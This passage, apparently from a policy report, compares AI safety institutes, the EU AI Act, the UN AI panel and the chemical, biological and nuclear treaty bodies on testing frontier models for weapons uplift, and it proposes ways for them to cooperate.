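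The report's account of uplift has aged less well, and a delegate who reads only the report would worry more about novices than the evidence now justifies. Bengio and colleagues give prominence to an Anthropic study in which models without safeguards provided substantial help with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. They describe earlier studies, which found little or no effect, as small and quickly outdated. They also mention a trial partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum whose results were not yet available, almost certainly the 153-novice trial in which AI made no significant difference to how many people finished.

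The report gives much less space to chemistry than to biology, because developers and researchers have tested chemistry less. It has no section on nuclear weapons. It therefore has the same gaps as the research it summarises, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would learn almost nothing from it about nuclear uplift.

### The institutes that run tests

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and other governments followed. In November 2024, ten of these bodies formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. They came from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Commission.

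Unlike the other bodies in this field, some AI safety institutes have tested frontier models for biological abilities before release. In November 2024, the British and American institutes published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that covered biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards. They could test the model because Anthropic let them, and neither institute had the power to stop its release.

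The network concentrates on method. In December 2025 its members dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name also suits governments that had tired of discussing safety, though it describes the members' work fairly well.

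In 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises it. Much of the guidance is about making tests comparable and measuring a model's full capabilities. This matters because a model may fail a biology test that it would have passed if the evaluators had given it more computing time. Outside reviewers suspected that this had happened in one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1.

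The Canadian institute argued separately that evaluators should be open about their purpose and method but withhold sensitive details, such as test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards. Publishing those questions could help an attacker, and developers might train on them, which would make the test unreliable. But when the details are withheld, a government outside the network has to take the result on trust.

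### European law

The European Union is the only one of these bodies that can give a developer an order. If a general-purpose model sold in the EU poses "systemic risk", the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the company that sells it to test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These extra duties began in August 2025, and the Act scheduled the Commission's enforcement powers to start a year later.

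The EU's code of practice from July 2025 explains how companies can comply with the AI Act. It lists four risks that they must always examine, including the risk that a model could make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks easier or more harmful. The EU therefore covers nuclear weapons, which the Seoul statement omitted. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it meets its duties under the Act in another way.

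The figure of 10²⁵ calculations measures how much computation went into training and does not directly indicate danger. The Commission can add a smaller general-purpose model to the list, but many specialised biological tools are not general-purpose models and need far less computing power. A company that signs the code must decide for itself how much weapons risk is acceptable and justify its choice to the Commission's AI Office. The Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, through the Commission, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

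The law does not reach everyone who could pose a risk. A hobbyist who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model is unlikely to notify the European Commission, and a foreign government that secretly trains a model for its own laboratories will not.

### A panel for every government

The United Nations, which has far more members, took up the subject later. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military uses of AI. The panel, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, launched its first report in New York on 1 July 2026, according to the digital policy project CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has released its...* (2026).

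The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as strictly scientific and non-political. It records where scientists agree and disagree about AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks. At the launch, however, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026).

The dialogue first met in Geneva a few days later. Fudan University (2026) explains that the panel supplies the evidence, while the dialogue lets all 193 UN members discuss it with companies, academics and civil society. The next session will be in New York in May 2027.

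The panel is limited to non-military AI, but it can still study much of the weapons problem, including chatbots used by terrorists and design tools used by drug companies. A government's secret weapons laboratory is harder to fit within that limit, although treaty inspectors would most want help there. The panel also has to cover jobs, human rights, children's safety and the environment, so it is unlikely to study the uplift question in much depth.

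### The same questions for everyone

The table compares the AI bodies and the treaty bodies on the same questions. Entries on binding power describe what each body or its treaty can require in general, because no treaty body has adopted a rule on AI models.

| Body | Names frontier models? | Has tested one or commissioned tests? | Access to developers? | Set a risk threshold? | Can bind anyone? | Members | Main documents |
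|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | In 2023 and 2024, but not in 2026 | No | Yes, companies attend and make pledges | Planned one in 2024 | No | 28 states in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 87 in 2026, plus the EU | Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi declarations |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes | No, it reviews other people's tests | Yes, as reviewers | No | No | Over 30 states and organisations nominate advisers | 2026 edition |
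| Network of AI institutes | Yes, as "advanced AI" | Yes, through its members | Yes, if developers agree | No | No | Nine states and the EU | Mission statement of 2024, British-American evaluation of 2024, guidance of 2026 |
| EU | Yes, as models with systemic risk | Requires developers to test, and may test models itself | Yes, by law | For computing power; companies set their own for weapons | Yes, developers | 27 states | AI Act, code of practice |
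| UN panel and dialogue | Cover AI in general, outside military use | No, the panel reviews research | Companies can take part in the dialogue | No | No | 193 states, with 40 experts on the panel | Resolution 79/325, preliminary report of 2026 |
| BWC meetings | No | No | No regular access | No | Yes, its parties | 189 states | Final document of 2022, draft report of October 2025 |
| OPCW | Yes, briefly | No | Through individual experts | No | Yes, its parties | 193 states | AI working group's report of 2026 |
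| IAEA | Discusses language models | None published on uplift | Through occasional meetings | No | Yes, states with safeguards agreements | 180 states | AI workshop summary of 2025 |
| NPT review conference | No | No | No | No | Yes, its parties | About 190 states | Draft outcome documents of 2026 |

Several of these entries were close calls. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) gets a "yes" for naming frontier models because its working group's report mentions them. The group also warned that people could use language models in ways that undermine the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it reported no test of a frontier model. Its contact with Google DeepMind staff was useful, but did not give it an unreleased model to examine.

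The BWC's entry on frontier models is "no". Its chair spoke about AI-designed viruses in August 2026, but he was describing what AI had done in biology, and his speech did not require anyone's agreement. The draft report that governments are negotiating does not name AI.

The network's "yes" depends on its members' work. Individual institutes test models for dangerous abilities, and as a group they have published advice on how to test. The IAEA's entry on tests covers published work on whether AI helps people get nuclear weapons, not the trials of language models that its staff may well have done for their own use.

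The entries on binding power do not show the biggest difference, which is whom the rules bind. The treaties bind states, whereas EU law binds developers directly but has no authority over a member of the public working in a garage laboratory in Brazil. Only the treaties make the weapons themselves illegal under international law.

### The case for the treaty bodies

One argument for letting the treaty bodies lead is that their membership is broader. The network's ten members cover 35 countries, counting every EU state, or about 18% of the OPCW's 193. China, India and Russia are not among them. A warning from a few American allies about a model may persuade Canada, but the Iranian or Russian government could easily dismiss it.

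The treaties are also more durable than the summits. Within 21 months, the summits stopped including a specific sentence on chemical and biological weapons. The subject disappeared without a vote because the next host had other priorities and the summits have no permanent rules requiring governments to return to it. The BWC is slow, but its ban applies regardless of who hosts that year's meeting.

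Weapons specialists can also judge how useful a model's answer would be to an attacker. Chemists at the OPCW, for example, would quickly see whether a plausible production plan would fail. They know which controlled materials an attacker would need and how inspectors might detect the attempt.

But only some of the treaty bodies have this expertise. The OPCW has chemists and designated laboratories. The BWC still has no scientific board, and secrecy keeps the IAEA from assessing a model's advice on bomb design. The idea that the treaty bodies should lead makes sense for chemistry but, at present, means very little for biology.

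### The case for the AI bodies

AI safety bodies can examine the models, some of them before public release. Their staff can stop a model from refusing questions, connect it to other software, and tell whether a poor result comes from the model or from a badly run test. A treaty body that wanted this ability would have to compete with AI companies for such staff and pay them from a budget that some of its members already resent.

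AI summits can also move faster than the treaty bodies. Governments went from a vague worry about biotechnology at Bletchley to an explicit passage on weapons in Seoul in less than seven months. BWC delegates began negotiating a science body in 2023 and have still not finished, while AI models released when they started have become obsolete.

A small group can also keep test results secret more easily. A good test might reveal that a model can find a way around a particular control. Ten institutes have some chance of keeping such a result private, but a body with 193 member states has almost none and would be under pressure to share it equally.

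The summits and institutes have moved quickly but made few decisions. The institutes depend on companies' goodwill except where the EU's law applies, and the summits did not set the threshold they had planned. The French institute recently advised evaluators with limited resources to begin by asking what decision a test will inform and which result would change it. Most governments do not license AI models, so they have no such decision to make and would respond to a worrying result by contacting the developer.

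### Where the two sides disagree

Which bodies should lead depends largely on where one thinks an attacker is easiest to stop. If that is at the model, through filters, vetted access and tests before release, the AI bodies are the natural leaders. If it is later, when the attacker orders DNA, buys chemicals or approaches a guarded building, governments already have laws and treaties that apply, whatever the attacker learned from a chatbot.

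Freely downloadable models make the later controls more important, because no institute can recall a model once people have copied it. Bengio and colleagues describe screening DNA orders as a way to keep attackers from getting the material they need. Screening works the same way whichever model designed the sequence. The BWC obliges its parties to prevent people on their territory from making biological weapons, so a government can treat screening as part of carrying out the treaty.

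On the other hand, waiting for the later controls to improve would be a poor plan, because many countries have not finished writing the treaties into their criminal law, while a company can add a filter in weeks. Both kinds of control are worth having, and who leads matters mainly for testing and for setting common rules.

The AI institutes should lead on testing, because no treaty body could build the necessary team before today's models are obsolete. But the institutes should not decide alone which results would be alarming. Testers tend to measure what is easy to measure, which has usually meant biology questions on a screen, and the OPCW's chemists or a working BWC science body could give them better questions. Common rules that China, Russia and Iran would also have to follow require a forum to which those countries belong. The UN dialogue may turn out to be one, but it has met only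 once and cannot bind its members.

### Proposals for working together

The OPCW's working group on AI wanted the organisation to strengthen its ties with UN bodies and with groups working on AI ethics and safety, to help it "remain informed". This aim is modest, given that the OPCW knows more about chemical weapons than anyone at an AI summit. The OPCW could also ask to help design tests of AI models for chemical risks, which would take few resources and fill an obvious gap.

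A more ambitious list comes from a dialogue among American, Chinese and other experts, run by INHR, a non-profit in Geneva, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington. The participants, who include retired generals and diplomats, formed a working group on AI and biology in 2024. In 2025 the group met experts at the BWC and at AI conferences in Geneva and Shanghai. INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* contains 20 proposals, endorsed by 15 organisations, including Tianjin University's biosafety centre and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. As a matter of policy, CNAS does not endorse such texts.

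The group wants governments to consider giving BWC parties scientific support on AI and other emerging technologies, within the science advisory mechanism that BWC delegates are already negotiating. It also wants each government to name an official contact for other governments on AI and biological security, and to share information about threats. It recommends testing models, robots and other tools together, because a harmless model may become more dangerous once it can operate a laboratory. It warns testers against checking a dangerous design by making it.

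Support from both Chinese and American organisations is encouraging, since the two countries develop most of the leading models and neither would accept rules written by the other. But the participants spoke only for themselves, and the list does not include a source of funding or an order of priority. The national contacts would be the easiest place to start. The CWC already requires every party to have a national authority, and nine countries have an institute in the AI network. Those nine governments could introduce their national authority to their AI institute without anyone's permission.

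The treaty bodies could also reduce legal uncertainty for researchers who study how much AI helps with weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, these researchers may inadvertently break national security laws or the BWC and CWC, especially if they run practical trials or publish the results. Many therefore use harmless substitute tasks. Both conventions allow work for protective purposes, so a careful test meant to improve safeguards should be lawful, but a cautious university lawyer may still hesitate to approve one. OPCW staff and the BWC's parties could explain what kinds of test they consider acceptable. This guidance would not replace national law, but it would help researchers more than another conference on the benefits and risks of AI.

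### The contacts that exist

No treaty body appears to have a standing agreement to exchange information with the summits, the network or the European AI Office. The existing links are mostly through individuals or occasional contacts. The OPCW's working group met in Shanghai at the base of an AI centre that China runs for the BRICS group of emerging economies. The United Nations, which also houses the BWC's support unit, has a nominee on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report. Teresa Ludermir, a Brazilian computer scientist, is a senior adviser to that report and a member of the UN's scientific panel.

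The nuclear field has had somewhat more regular contact, through meetings that the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation held with the Frontier Model Forum in 2025. The IAEA did not help organise them.

Such contacts take little effort and are often useful, but they depend on particular people staying in their jobs, and nobody is obliged to pass on a warning. If an AI institute found that a new model could reliably help a novice make a toxic chemical, it would presumably tell the developer and its own government. Whether anybody told the OPCW would depend on personal contacts.
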